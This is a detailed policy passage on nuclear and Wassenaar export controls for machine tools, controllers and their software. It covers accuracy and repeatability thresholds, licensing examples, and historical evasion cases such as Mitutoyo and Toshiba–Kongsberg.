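An axis's measured accuracy varies with temperature, so an accuracy limit means little without a test method. The NSG uses the 1988 edition of ISO 230/2, an international standard for testing the positioning of machine axes. The machine and the measuring instrument must stay at the same temperature for 12 hours before the test and throughout it. In the period before the test, the slides must keep moving as they will during the measurements. Otherwise, one degree of warming could lengthen half a metre of steel by almost as much as a 6 µm limit allows.

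The measuring instrument must be at least four times as accurate as the machine is expected to be, which means accurate to 1.5 µm for a machine near the limit. The tester steps the axis being tested from one end of its travel to the other at full speed, with the other axes held at the middle of their travel. Any error correction that will ship with the machine stays on during the test.

Testing every machine this way would be slow and expensive, so a builder may instead declare a "stated" accuracy for a whole model. The builder measures five machines, averages the results for each axis, and submits the averages to the national authority. If the authority accepts them, they replace individual tests.

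Suppose that five machines of a three-axis milling model measure 5.6, 5.9, 6.2, 6.4 and 6.9 µm on their best axis. The stated accuracy is

(5.6 + 5.9 + 6.2 + 6.4 + 6.9) / 5 = 31.0 / 5 = 6.2 µm.

This figure is worse than 6 µm, so the model is not on the control list. Two of the five machines would be on the list if an official judged them individually, so their buyers get more accurate machines than the limit is meant to allow without a licence.

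The rules address part of this problem through periodic checks on models close to the limit. The builder of an unlisted mill or lathe with a stated accuracy of 8 µm or better, or an unlisted grinder with 6 µm or better, should have to reaffirm the figure every eighteen months. This covers the model in the example. If a better ball screw later brought its average down to 5.9 µm, the next reaffirmation should put it on the list, though by then the builder might have sold machines without a licence for more than a year.

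### The Wassenaar limits in the EU list

The European Union's list contains both sets of rules. Entry 2B001 comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, and entry 2B201 repeats the NSG limits for machines that 2B001 does not already cover. In the version that the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published on 14 November 2025, 2B001 applies to a machine if the unidirectional positioning repeatability of at least one linear axis is equal to or better than these values:

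| Type of machine | Travel under 1 m | Travel from 1 m to under 4 m | Travel of 4 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning, two or more contouring axes | 0.9 µm | 1.1 µm | 1.1 µm |
| Milling, three linear axes and one rotary | 0.9 µm | 1.1 µm | 1.1 µm |
| Milling, five or more axes at once | 0.9 µm | 1.4 µm | 6.0 µm |
| Grinding, three or four axes at once | 1.1 µm | 1.1 µm | 1.1 µm |
| Grinding, five or more axes at once | 1.1 µm | 1.4 µm | 6.0 µm |

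The entry also covers several specialised types, such as machines that can drill holes more than 5 m deep, and laser or water-jet cutters with two accurate rotary axes.

Five axes are enough to bring a mill under the NSG rules, but 2B001 also requires the machine to be highly repeatable. The repeatability limit in 2B001 is much looser for very large five-axis machines, some of which the NSG list leaves out. This fits Wassenaar's concern with conventional arms, since aircraft and ships have large parts. An ordinary three-axis mill does not fall under 2B001 however precise it is, but it falls under 2B201 if its positioning accuracy is good enough.

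The two entries also differ in ways that seem unintended. 2B001 exempts machines limited to making dental prostheses or engraved jewellery parts, but 2B201 does not. Read literally, the entries control a five-axis machine for milling dental crowns under the nuclear heading but not under the one for conventional arms. A milling model with a stated accuracy of exactly 6.0 µm is on the EU list, which uses "equal to or less", but not on the NSG list, which requires a figure better than 6 µm.

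Suppose the builder of the 6.2 µm mill adds a table that tilts and turns, with both movements under contouring control. Under the NSG rules, the new version is on the list because it has two contouring rotary axes, and its accuracy no longer matters. The exclusion for large mills does not apply, because it requires the X axis to have a positioning accuracy worse than 30 µm.

In the EU, the officer has to look at 2B001 first, and the 6.2 µm figure does not help there. The builder must supply a repeatability figure as well. If every linear axis travels less than 1 m, the result depends on the best axis as follows:

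| Stated repeatability of the five-axis version | EU entry | Must the builder reaffirm repeatability? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 µm | 2B001 | no |
| 1.5 µm | 2B201 | yes, every eighteen months |
| 2.5 µm | 2B201 | no |

The middle row reflects Wassenaar's version of the five-machine rule, under which the builder must reaffirm any stated figure within 0.7 µm of the limit, here up to 1.6 µm. All three versions need a licence to leave the EU, so adding the table moves the machine from unlisted to listed.

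### From accuracy to repeatability

The measure appears to have changed in the first half of the 2010s. Watts and colleagues were still comparing machines by positioning accuracy in 2009. A correction to the American export rules, reproduced by the trade-compliance site Visual Compliance (2015), deleted the definition of "positioning accuracy" from the edition dated 1 January 2015. This suggests that the United States had already dropped the term from its Wassenaar-based entries by then.

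The likely reason is that, under an accuracy limit, the status of machine A in the invented example earlier would change once a technician corrected its constant error. The NSG limit partly addresses this by counting "all compensations available", but a buyer with a laser instrument can still work out a better correction after delivery. A fixed correction does not change repeatability, so repeatability is a better guide to the accuracy a determined owner could eventually get from the machine.

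The two kinds of limit are not directly comparable. Under ISO 230-2, the repeatability of an axis is four times the standard deviation of its landings at the position where they scatter most. Machine A's five landings have a standard deviation of 0.71 µm, so its repeatability is 2.8 µm. Machine B's figures are 3.4 µm and 13.6 µm. Machine A could easily meet a 6 µm accuracy limit once corrected, but its repeatability is far above the 0.9 µm in 2B001. Its standard deviation would have to fall to about 0.22 µm to reach that limit.

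For an axis of more than 2 m, the tester measures stretches of 2 m each and reports the best result. A 9 m axis needs three stretches, with gaps of 0.75 m before, between and after them. If the results are 6.8, 5.9 and 7.1 µm, the tester reports 5.9 µm, which puts a five-axis mill with that axis below the 6.0 µm limit. One stretch below the limit is enough, presumably because the owner could do the most demanding work there.

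The NSG list still uses accuracy as measured by the 1988 test. Under a footnote in the EU list, builders who calculate accuracy by the 1997 or 2006 edition of the standard should consult their national authority. A firm may therefore have to produce figures by two methods for a single model.

### How the limits age

A fixed limit becomes less selective as ordinary machines improve. If most new mills can meet a limit that only the best once met, licensing officers spend more of their time reviewing sales to mould shops and car-part suppliers. Tightening the limit frees those sales from licensing but may also release machines that weapons factories still find hard to get.

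The NSG's axis limit is more outdated than its accuracy limit. It covers every five-axis metal-cutting mill outside the exclusions, whatever its price, including types that Chinese firms now build in large numbers. Having five axes alone is no longer much of an indication that a nuclear programme would struggle to obtain a machine. The 2B001 limits cover fewer machines, but they need continual revision.

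Published accounts report no change to these thresholds in recent revisions. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records only one change to 2B001, which moved the definitions of two terms for fly-cutting machines. A further update, Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide from a vendor of export-compliance software, does not report any change to the machine-tool entry. Neither does The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), which covers the European Commission's September announcement. Both say the update adjusted some technical parameters, but neither lists them all, so an exporter would still need to check the regulation itself.

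The addition most closely related to machine tools is a type of inductive rotary encoder, which AEB lists among the electronic components. Encoders have many uses outside machine tools.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated the control lists to reflect technological change and market trends, although Russia has consistently vetoed additions since 2022, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

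### Designs that stop just short

Builders can see from any published limit exactly how good an unlicensed machine may be. A builder who wants to avoid paperwork can legally offer a four-axis mill with a stated accuracy of 6.1 µm. Even customers with legitimate uses may prefer such a machine because it arrives sooner.

Because the Wassenaar limits change in steps, two machines that could make nearly the same parts can fall on different sides of them. A five-axis mill with a repeatability of 3 µm is outside 2B001 if its longest axis travels 3.9 m, but inside it at 4.0 m. This matters less in the EU, because 2B201 covers both machines unless their X-axis positioning accuracy is worse than 30 µm.

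A buyer might also purchase a machine below the limit and upgrade it later. Entry 2B008 of the EU list covers one such upgrade by controlling tilting spindles and tables with two contouring rotary axes, so the parts that would turn a three-axis mill into a five-axis one need their own licence. Catch-all rules can apply to an unlisted machine, but only if the authorities learn that it is going to a weapons factory.

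### Relying on the maker's figures

The five-machine rule relies heavily on the builder's honesty because it does not require a random sample or an outside tester. A builder might have ten machines in stock, measuring 5.2, 5.3, 5.5, 5.6, 5.7, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3 µm. Their average is 5.78 µm, which would put the model on the NSG list. The builder could keep it off the list without falsifying any measurement by reporting only the five worst machines, which average 6.1 µm. An authority can refuse to accept that figure, but would need several machines, a temperature-controlled room and a good laser instrument to show that it is misleading.

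Mitutoyo, a Japanese maker of precision measuring equipment, went beyond selecting its figures and understated the accuracy of some of its coordinate measuring machines so that they appeared not to need a licence. These machines measure the size and shape of a finished part in three dimensions, and a centrifuge factory needs one, or something similar, to check its rotors. The NSG list covers those with three or more axes if their maximum error is no more than 1.7 + L/800 µm, where L is the measured length in millimetres, which gives 2.2 µm for a length of 400 mm. As with machine tools, nobody can tell by looking at a machine whether it meets the limit.

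The case came to light in Libya. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found one of Mitutoyo's devices there in late 2003 or early 2004, at a site that had belonged to the country's nuclear weapons programme, according to the NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security. Toki and Lieggi (2008) report that in 2001 two measuring devices went through Mitutoyo's Singapore subsidiary to Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian firm that made centrifuge parts for the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. An associate of Khan's then moved them to Libya through Dubai. Toki and Lieggi imply that inspectors found both devices in Libya, while the NTI mentions only one.

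Japanese police searched the company in February 2006. The initial suspicion was over exports to China and Thailand, and the company's president told reporters, "I believe we were not aware of any illegality," The Japan Times (2006) reported. The charges that reached court concerned five devices sent to a subsidiary in Malaysia through Singapore between 2001 and 2005.

Four former executives admitted the charges, and on 25 June 2007 a Tokyo court gave them prison sentences of two to three years. Malaysiakini's *M'sian nuclear deal* reports that the sentences were suspended, which the NTI's account does not mention. The court also fined the company ¥45 million, or about $350,000. The government's penalty probably hurt the company more. It banned Mitutoyo from exporting anything for six months from 3 July 2007, Quality Magazine's *Industry News* (2007) reported, and restricted its exports of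 computer-controlled measuring machines for another two and a half years.

Toki and Lieggi write that Mitutoyo's exports to its Singapore subsidiary rose from 20 or 30 machines a year to about 200 between 1992 and 1995. The increase could have had an innocent explanation, such as growing demand in the region, but it was a warning sign that officials could have asked about without testing any machines for accuracy.

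A second Japanese case involved machine tools themselves. Horkos, a Hiroshima builder with about 665 employees, is believed to have exported around 650 machining centres and other machine tools without a licence between 2000 and 2008, according to King's College London. Its staff falsely labelled them as models with lower specifications. That is about 80 machines a year, so these exports were a regular part of the business.

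The Horkos machines appear to have had five axes, which an inspector could see even if the label were false. Axis count is a cruder guide than accuracy to what a machine can make, but a customs officer with some training can check the rotary axes against the shipping papers in a few minutes. However, the officer cannot tell by looking whether all five axes can move at once, because that depends on the controller and its software.

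## Controlling the controller and its software when they are sold separately

A machine tool and its controller are often shipped from different countries, as Toshiba Machine's propeller mills and their Kongsberg controllers were. A five-axis mill cannot cut a curved blade without a controller to coordinate its motors. If a control list covered only complete machines, a buyer could assemble a restricted machine from two unrestricted shipments.

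A buyer can also split the order further, buying a three-axis mill, a tilting table and a five-axis controller from three firms. The mill may not be accurate enough to be on the NSG list, and the list has no entry for tables, but the three parts together make a five-axis mill that is on it.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no complete answer to this problem. Under a general note to its list, governments should stop exporters from defeating the controls by shipping component parts, and have committed to keep looking for "a workable definition for component parts". Under another note, officials should treat a listed component inside an unlisted product as the real export if it is the principal element of the product and could feasibly be removed. Both notes leave a lot to judgment, so the drafters wrote more specific rules for machine tools.

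### Machines without a controller

The NSG entry for machine tools, 1.B.2, uses the phrase "can be equipped with" to cover machines sold without a controller, so a builder cannot avoid the control by leaving the controller out. American rules take the same approach in *The Commerce Control List* (1996), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps up to date. As of August 2026, the list's most explicit entry was for certain flow-forming machines, which press metal over a rotating form to make parts such as rocket motor cases. It covers machines that can take a numerical control unit "even when not equipped with such units at delivery".

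The weak point is that the rule relies on the manufacturer's own technical specifications to establish what a machine can be equipped with. A mill with three linear axes and two motor-driven rotary axes is on the NSG list if its specifications include a five-axis controller. If they include only 3+2 machining, the builder can argue that the machine has no contouring rotary axes. This is plainly true of some machines, because the rotary table locks into a limited number of fixed positions. On others, the motors and encoders would work well with a better controller, but an official would need an engineer's help to recognize this.

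Nobody can measure an axis's positioning accuracy until a controller moves it, and that accuracy depends partly on the controller's error correction. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which contains the EU list discussed above, addresses this problem by defining "all compensations available" as the model's accuracy after every feasible measure the manufacturer has to reduce systematic errors. An officer should therefore judge a bare three-axis mill by the best accuracy figure for its model, even though the shipment does not include the correction software.

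### The software as the controlled item

The NSG list restricts the controller's software instead of the unit. Item 1.D.3 covers software that enables electronic devices to function as a numerical control unit and can coordinate five or more axes for contouring control. Under a note to the item, this applies whether the software is shipped separately or already inside a unit. Because the item refers to "any combination of electronic devices", it covers software running on an office computer with an extra circuit board as well as software running in a purpose-built cabinet.

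The American equivalent, entry 2D002, has the same threshold, covering software for coordinating "more than 4 axes". Under either rule, a five-axis controller needs a licence because of the software installed in it. An exporter could ship the controller without the software and send the software later, but the software would then need the licence.

The United States also lists the units themselves, under a much lighter control. Entry 2B991 covers several kinds of less capable controller, along with machine tools that fall short of the main entries. It applies for anti-terrorism reasons only, which in practice means licences for a small number of countries, although separate sanctions on Russia go much further. Entry 2D002 applies for national security and nuclear non-proliferation reasons as well. For general-purpose controllers, the American entries work out as follows:

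| Controller | Entry for the unit | Entry for its software |
|---|---|---|
| Three axes, smallest step 0.01 mm, cannot read CAD data | none | none |
| Two axes, smallest step 0.0001 mm | 2B991 | 2D991 (light control) |
| Four axes | 2B991 | 2D991 (light control) |
| Five axes, smallest step 0.0001 mm | 2B991 | 2D002 |

The NSG list has a notable gap for two-axis controllers like the one in the table. It restricts lathes by accuracy, but 1.D.3 has no accuracy test, so a two-axis controller falls outside it however fine its steps. Item 1.D.2 covers software "specially designed or modified" for a listed machine, so it would apply if a supplier adapted the controller's software to a listed lathe, but not to a standard product that suits hundreds of lathes. The separate control on controllers therefore restricts complex shapes much more than precision.

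This gap is probably tolerable, because even a good controller cannot correct the scatter in a poor lathe's positioning. A precise machine is usually harder to obtain than a good controller.

### How control moved from the unit to its software

Control lists once named the numerical control unit itself. The European Union's first common list, adopted in December 1994, put these units in the same entry as machine tools, along with motion control boards, the circuit boards that can turn an ordinary computer into a controller. By 2001 the main American entry covered only machines, 2D002 covered the software for controlling more than four axes, and the units had moved down to 2B991.

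The current 2B991 still has traces of the older approach. One line covers units with four axes, and another covers units with two, three or four axes that can read CAD data directly. A five-axis unit comes under the entry only through a third line, which covers units that can move in steps smaller than 0.001 mm. Someone drafting a light control from scratch would be unlikely to stop at four axes, but the wording makes sense if a stricter entry once covered units with more.

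The lists give no reason for the change, but a likely one is that builders began making controllers from standard computer parts. The same hardware could then run three axes or five, depending on the program loaded into it. A rule based on hardware would either cover many ordinary industrial computers or miss some capable controllers. Regulators had already listed boards as well as cabinets in the older entries to keep up with changes in hardware. A rule based on software covers the part that determines how many axes the controller can run.

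Export controls are also harder to enforce on the software than on the controller. A customs officer can open a crate and find a controller cabinet, but software can cross a border without passing through customs. One licensed copy might also run in several cabinets, unless the supplier has tied it to a particular unit.

The NSG list still names control hardware for several other machines, including robots that handle high explosives, vibration test systems, and the winding machines that wrap fibre into tubes for centrifuge rotors. This hardware is mostly specific to one kind of equipment, so officials can recognise it by its purpose, whereas a machine-tool controller is a general product with thousands of legitimate buyers.

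Both the American and EU lists also cover some of the hardware that makes a machine accurate. Entry 2B006 covers linear encoders specially designed for machine tools if their error is less than 800 + (600 × L/1,000) nanometres, where L is the measuring length in millimetres. For a one-metre encoder, the limit is 1.4 µm. Someone who buys a bare frame and a controller from separate suppliers may therefore need a third licensed item, the encoders, to match the accuracy of a good complete machine.

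### Software outside the control

The most widely used exemption is for programs that prepare work for a machine. Item 1.D.2 of the NSG list does not cover part-programming software that generates command codes but "does not allow direct use of equipment" for machining. In the turbine-blade example at the start, the controller's own software would not be exempt, but the CAM program and the postprocessor would be, even though nobody could write the blade's 1,300 lines by hand.

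The exemption is practical, since a great many engineering firms use CAM programs and a tool path is useless without a machine to follow it. But the boundary is becoming less clear, because some controllers can read a CAD model and prepare their own instructions. A product that both writes the program and runs the machine does not fit the exemption's wording. If a part is itself on the control list, as forming tools for centrifuge bellows are, the program for cutting it could also count as controlled technology, which the NSG defines to include instructions recorded on disk.

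The NSG also exempts five-axis software that the maker of the controller or the machine has specially designed or modified to run an unlisted machine tool. Without this exemption, a machine could be free of the nuclear control while its software needed a nuclear licence. The United States instead exempts software for items "not specified by Category 2", the whole chapter of the American list on materials processing. That chapter includes the lightly controlled machines in 2B991, so the American exemption can exclude software that the NSG's would cover.

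Read literally, the American rules can require more licences for software than for the machine it runs. For example, a large five-axis mill with a tilting spindle, made for rough cuts on aircraft parts, might have an X axis that travels 3 m with a positioning accuracy of 40 µm. Its best repeatability on any axis might be 5 µm. The NSG list excludes this mill because of its long travel and low accuracy, so software made specially for it is exempt too. The mill also falls outside the strict entries in the American list, but its tilting spindle puts it in 2B991, so the American exemption does not apply to its software. This is probably an accident, because the entries numbered in the 990s are American additions and the exemption appears to have been written for a list without them.

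Any exemption for software made to run an unlisted machine depends on the software staying on that machine. The controller's model of the machine records where the rotary axes are and how far each axis can travel. If "modified" means only that the supplier has filled in those values, a skilled technician may be able to replace them with the values for a different machine. An officer applying the exemption should therefore ask whether anything prevents the software from running on other machines.

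General software rules add further exemptions. Under the NSG list, approval to export a machine also covers the minimum software that the same end user needs to install, operate, maintain or repair it, but not source code, the human-readable text from which programmers could build a new version. A supplier may also send a correction for a fault in a legally exported item, provided the correction does not otherwise improve the item's performance.

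The European rule similarly exempts the minimum necessary "object code", the machine-readable form of a program, for items whose export the authorities have approved. Unlike the NSG note, it does not mention the same end user.

Both lists also exempt software in the public domain, and software that shops sell without restriction and users can install without much help from the supplier. Open-source motion software that anyone may download and pass on therefore falls outside the control, however many axes it can coordinate. High-end commercial controllers generally don't qualify, because a machine builder needs the supplier's help to fit one to a new machine. That help may be more valuable than the program, since a weapons programme that started from free software would have to do the tuning, error correction and testing itself.

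### Codes that release hidden performance

Manufacturers often sell the same hardware at several levels of performance and use software to limit the cheaper versions. A customer can later pay for a code that removes the limit. An unlisted product can therefore become a listed one without anyone shipping a new part.

The lists deal with this directly for frequency changers, which alter the frequency of an electricity supply so that a motor turns at a chosen speed. Uranium centrifuges need them to spin their rotors, and machine tools use them to drive fast spindles. Entry 3A225 of the American list, which matches the NSG's limits, covers those that have all of the following:

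- multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, roughly the power of a dim light bulb
- operation at 600 Hz or more
- frequency control better than 0.2%, which at 600 Hz means within 1.2 Hz

A simple two-pole motor turns once per cycle, so 600 Hz corresponds to 36,000 revolutions a minute. Suppose a manufacturer builds a drive with circuits that could reach 1,000 Hz and software that limits it to 550 Hz. The American entry requires officials to consider both hardware and software limits when classifying the drive, and the NSG list lets each government decide on the same basis. The manufacturer can therefore sell the drive as an unlisted product if the software limit is real.

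The control then applies to whatever would remove the limit. The NSG list covers "software" and "encryption keys/codes" specially designed to raise an unlisted frequency changer's performance to the listed level. The United States puts both in entry 3D202. The European Commission puts the software in 3D225 and the codes or keys, which it classes as technology, in 3E225. A code needs a licence just as the finished drive would, even if it is only a few characters long and the supplier sends it by email or reads it out over the telephone.

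This approach lets manufacturers keep one production line and sell the limited version freely to pump and fan makers. If a customer can bypass the lock by changing a setting, however, the unlisted drive is not effectively limited, and the rule on codes serves no purpose. The NSG applies the same rule to high-speed cameras, which weapons designers use to film explosive tests. American controls on chip-making machines contain a related rule.

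The NSG list has no such rule for machine-tool controllers, where it would be just as useful. Suppose a supplier ships a four-axis controller that already holds the code for a fifth axis, and later sells a key to activate it. Item 1.D.3 covers software "capable of" controlling five axes, and lawyers could read this in two ways:

- If dormant software counts as capable, the controller needed a licence from the start, even if the customer never wanted a fifth axis.
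- If only working functions count, the controller was free to leave, and the list does not clearly cover the key. The NSG defines software as a collection of programs, and a key is not a program.

An authority might still classify the key as technology for using five-axis software, as the EU does with keys for frequency changers. But that classification would depend on a licensing officer's interpretation, which a supplier could reasonably dispute. Adding the frequency-changer wording to the machine-tool entries would settle the matter.

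### A machine without its controller

A hypothetical machine-tool company in a country outside the export control groups wants to sell five-axis mills under its own name. It buys the bodies from an Italian builder and the controllers from an American supplier.

The Italian builder applies to export a mill body with three linear and two rotary axes. The X axis travels 800 mm, and the stated repeatability of the best axis is 2.0 µm. The officer would classify it in this order:

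1. The machine cuts metal, and its specification allows for a five-axis controller, so the missing cabinet makes no difference.
2. Entry 2B001 requires a repeatability of 0.9 µm or better for a five-axis mill with axes this short. The body does not meet that limit.
3. Entry 2B201 covers any mill with two contouring rotary axes. The body meets this test whatever its accuracy.
4. The exclusion for large mills requires more than 2 m of X-axis travel, and the mill is not a special-purpose machine. No exclusion applies, so the body needs a licence.

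The officer can check the drawings, count the axes, and ask the builder how it arrived at the repeatability figure. The file should also contain the buyer's end-use statement, but it won't show which controller the buyer will install, because another company is supplying the controller. If the buyer promises to use the machine only for 3+2 work, nothing in the machine body will enforce that promise.

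### A controller for a foreign machine builder

The American supplier then applies to export a standard five-axis controller with its motors and drives. The hardware can move the axes in steps of 0.0001 mm, so it falls under 2B991, which would rarely require a licence. The controller's software coordinates five axes, so it falls under 2D002. The exemption does not apply because the software is a general-purpose product that was not designed for a machine outside Category 2. The officer therefore treats the shipment according to the software's classification.

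The drives need a separate check because a spindle's frequency changer that can run at 800 Hz with close control may meet the limits in 3A225. Under a U.S. note, that entry covers frequency changers meant for machine tools only if they would still meet the limits once removed from the machine. A drive that works just as well on a test bench would meet that condition, and the shipment would then contain a second item controlled for nuclear reasons.

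The American officer knows how many axes the controller can coordinate but has no figure for positioning accuracy, which depends on a machine that the United States is not exporting. The Italian officer has the machine's figures but not the controller's. Either officer could ask the buyer which model the parts are for, and the two governments could compare the answers, but the list entries don't require either step.

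Both officers may be unable to find out who will use the finished mill. The company is buying parts for stock and may not have a customer yet, so its end-use statement can truthfully name only its own factory. This is how foreign controllers reach Russia inside Chinese machines.

### A later software upgrade

A year later the supplier offers new software for controllers it has already exported. The answer depends on what the new software does, and the NSG rules lead to these results:

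| What the supplier sends | Does it need a new licence? |
|---|---|
| A correction for a fault, with no other improvement | No, if the controller left legally |
| Software that adds a fifth axis to a four-axis controller | Yes, under 1.D.3, unless made for an unlisted machine |
| A new version of five-axis software with better motion control | Yes, with the same exception, because it improves performance |
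| A key that activates a dormant fifth axis | Unclear |
| A new CAM program that only writes part programs | No |

An upgrade to error correction is harder to classify. Suppose a three-axis mill was sold with a positioning accuracy of 6.4 µm, just outside the NSG limit, and new compensation software improves it to 5.6 µm. If the manufacturer already had that software at the time of sale, it should have included the correction in the accuracy figure, and the mill should have had a licence. If the software was developed afterwards, the original sale was proper. The new software could still fall under 1.D.2, because it would run a machine that now meets the limit. However, unlike the frequency-changer rule, 1.D.2 does not mention software that raises an unlisted machine to the listed level.

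The general approval for repair and maintenance software also covers only the end user named in the original licence. If that licence named the machine-tool company and the finished mill is now in a customer's factory, the approval does not cover software that the supplier sends directly to the customer. The supplier may still send the customer a pure fault correction, because the NSG's note on corrections requires only that the original export was legal.

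Officials learn of a software upgrade only if the supplier applies for a licence, because customs has no physical shipment to inspect and the download looks much like any other. If the supplier does apply, the licensing officer can compare the old and new versions on paper, but needs the supplier's help to establish which locked functions are already installed. The application may give the controller's serial number, but this identifies the controller cabinet, not the machine it is now connected to.

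## Checking a licence application, and how the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale passed

An officer reviewing a licence application works mainly from the exporter's own description of the goods, the buyer and the intended use. The officer first decides whether any list entry covers the item and, if one does, goes on to judge the risk. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, a law-review study of CoCom's weaknesses, gives four questions that the US Defense Department asked in the 1980s about civilian goods with a possible military use:

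- Does the item suit the civilian purpose that the buyer states?
- Is there evidence that the buyer does military work to which the item could apply?
- How difficult would it be to divert the item to a military purpose?
- Could the buyer do so without anyone detecting it?

An exporter who describes a listed machine as an unlisted one can avoid all four questions, because the officer has no reason to ask them. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway each misdescribed their goods to their own government in this way, and both governments allowed the exports.

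### What the Soviet Union ordered

Wicken's 1988 study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, traces the sale to the autumn of 1979, when Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation, asked a small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, to find a supplier of computer-controlled mills. Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four MBP-110 propeller mills for about $17 million. Each mill was two storeys high, weighed 100 to 120 tonnes, could move nine axes at once and could cut a propeller up to 11 m across.

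The Soviet negotiators insisted that the controllers come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned arms maker, and that both Kongsberg and Toshiba Machine deliver better equipment than CoCom allowed. CoCom rules at the time permitted machine-tool controllers that moved two axes together, or three with special permission, and prohibited controllers built around a programmable computer. Kongsberg signed a contract worth about $2 million on 24 April 1981. According to Wrubel, it had one agreement with Toshiba Machine, which would fit the controllers before shipment, and another directly with Tekmashimport.

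Toshiba Machine's usual export agent, the large trading house C. Itoh, handled the shipment. Wako Koeki stayed in the background because its trade with Vietnam had already drawn the attention of Japanese export officials. In a second deal, Toshiba Machine sold four smaller five-axis mills for $10.7 million. It left Kongsberg out of that deal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*, which draws on an inquiry by two law firms that Toshiba hired.

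Both sellers believed they had lost business by obeying the rules. Time magazine reported the law firms' finding that Toshiba Machine had turned down a similar Soviet request in the mid-1970s and that a French competitor, Ratier-Forest, had apparently taken the order. When the Soviets came back, Toshiba Machine's president told the export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business". Kongsberg's controller division had hardly ever made a profit and was facing closure. It had also chosen to specialise in controllers for complicated machines, which it could not legally sell to its Soviet customers.

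### What each licensing office saw

The two companies told their governments the following:

| | What the exporter declared | What the Leningrad shipyard received |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine, first sale | Model TDP 70/110, a boring machine with two axes | Model MBP-110, a propeller mill with nine axes |
| Kongsberg | The two-axis version of its NC2000 controller | A version that could coordinate nine axes |
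| Toshiba Machine, second sale | Drilling machines | Propeller mills with five axes |

In Japan, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) decided whether to grant a licence without review by any other department. Toshiba Machine applied on 19 May 1981, saying the machines would help improve Leningrad's electric power supply. None of the inspectors questioned the application, and nobody noticed later that the company had shipped a different model.

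In Norway, Bernard John Green, who ran Kongsberg's sales to communist countries, signed the application to the Ministry of Trade in 1982. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that Kongsberg labelled the goods as spare parts for a civilian site in Leningrad. The ministry had also made deception easy by habitually approving controllers without asking how many axes they could coordinate, although the rule depended on that number. In August 1977 Kongsberg had given the ministry a list of products headed "NATO Embargo", with a comment that the NC2000 was new and not under embargo. Later applications for the NC2000 referred to this list and left out the number of axes.

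Neither country's customs service could check such goods physically. Wicken writes that in practice both countries relied on firms to police themselves and on officials to read the paperwork. Wrubel cites figures from Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official who wanted stricter controls, showing six Norwegian officials overseeing export licensing and 488 in the US Commerce Department's licensing office. The United States had far more exports to license, but six people could not have examined many applications closely.

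An inspection might not have helped much. The two firms downgraded the nine-axis mills before shipment, and Kongsberg employees restored them in Leningrad. When Soviet engineers visited the Japanese factory to see the machines run, Toshiba Machine demonstrated simple functions during working hours and the full range after the other staff had gone home. An inspector who asked for a demonstration at the port would probably have seen the machine do what the paperwork described. Someone who knew machine tools might still have asked why a boring machine had slides and joints it did not appear to need.

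### What the two files would have revealed together

Both exporters falsely declared two axes and a civilian site in Leningrad, so the two governments would have found nothing wrong by simply comparing their files.

Neither ministry had asked about most of the details that did not fit, the first of which was the price. King's College London puts the sale at $17.4 million for four machines, or $4.35 million each. Wrubel gives the catalogue price of the nine-axis model as $4 million to $5 million, so the Soviets were paying the nine-axis price for what was supposed to be a two-axis machine. The declared model, the TDP 70/110, did not appear in Toshiba Machine's sales brochures, so an officer who looked for its price would have found none.

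Kongsberg's price was suspicious too. Wicken values the controllers for the four Toshiba machines sent to Leningrad at 16 million kroner, or 4 million each. A few years earlier, Kongsberg had sold 58 controllers to a factory in Volgodonsk for 42 million kroner, or about 0.72 million each, less than a fifth of the Leningrad price. Inflation and the programming equipment in the later order may explain some of the difference, but it is too large for the Leningrad units to have been standard two-axis controllers with a few extras.

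The Norwegian package also included software for designing and making propellers, which a power utility has no use for. It is also odd that a Japanese builder would go to Norway for a two-axis controller it could buy at home. Together, a Japanese official who knew that the Soviet customer had insisted on Kongsberg and a Norwegian official who knew that Kongsberg specialised in multi-axis control would have had good reason to ask what the machine was for.

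The strongest clue was the installation site, the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg had supplied controllers to the shipyard in the mid-1970s, and its engineers returned there to install the new ones. If MITI had asked where the Norwegians would be working, an honest answer would have been a shipyard. Kongsberg could have lied about that too, but the lie would have had to match its travel arrangements and service contract.

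CoCom had a procedure for goods that passed through a second member country. The importing government issued a certificate confirming that the goods were coming in and would not leave again without its approval, and later verified delivery. This could have brought the Norwegian controllers to MITI's attention. But CoCom designed the procedure for controlled goods, and a controller within the two-axis limit would presumably not have needed a certificate. Norway was also lax about certificates. According to Wicken, it did not demand them for controllers going to Kongsberg's French partner, even after a CoCom meeting in 1976 made clear that it should.

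MITI had no Norwegian file to compare with the licence application for the five-axis mills. Its only safeguard was scepticism about drilling machines that cost nearly $2.7 million each.

### How the sale came to light

Wako Koeki's Moscow representative, Kumagai, had lost his job and reportedly threatened to reveal the sale unless someone paid for his silence. Nobody did, and in December 1985 he wrote to CoCom describing the sale, although according to the inquiry that Toshiba commissioned, he wrote to MITI. Pentagon officials said instead that they had discovered the sale by piecing together a series of clues. Both accounts may be partly true.

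*The Toshiba Case* (1990), a since-declassified article in the CIA's internal journal, dates the first American intelligence on the sale to early or mid-1986. Washington used it in a protest to Tokyo, which denied the allegations. In December 1986 Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, presented more complete evidence, but Japan rejected that too, relying on information from Toshiba.

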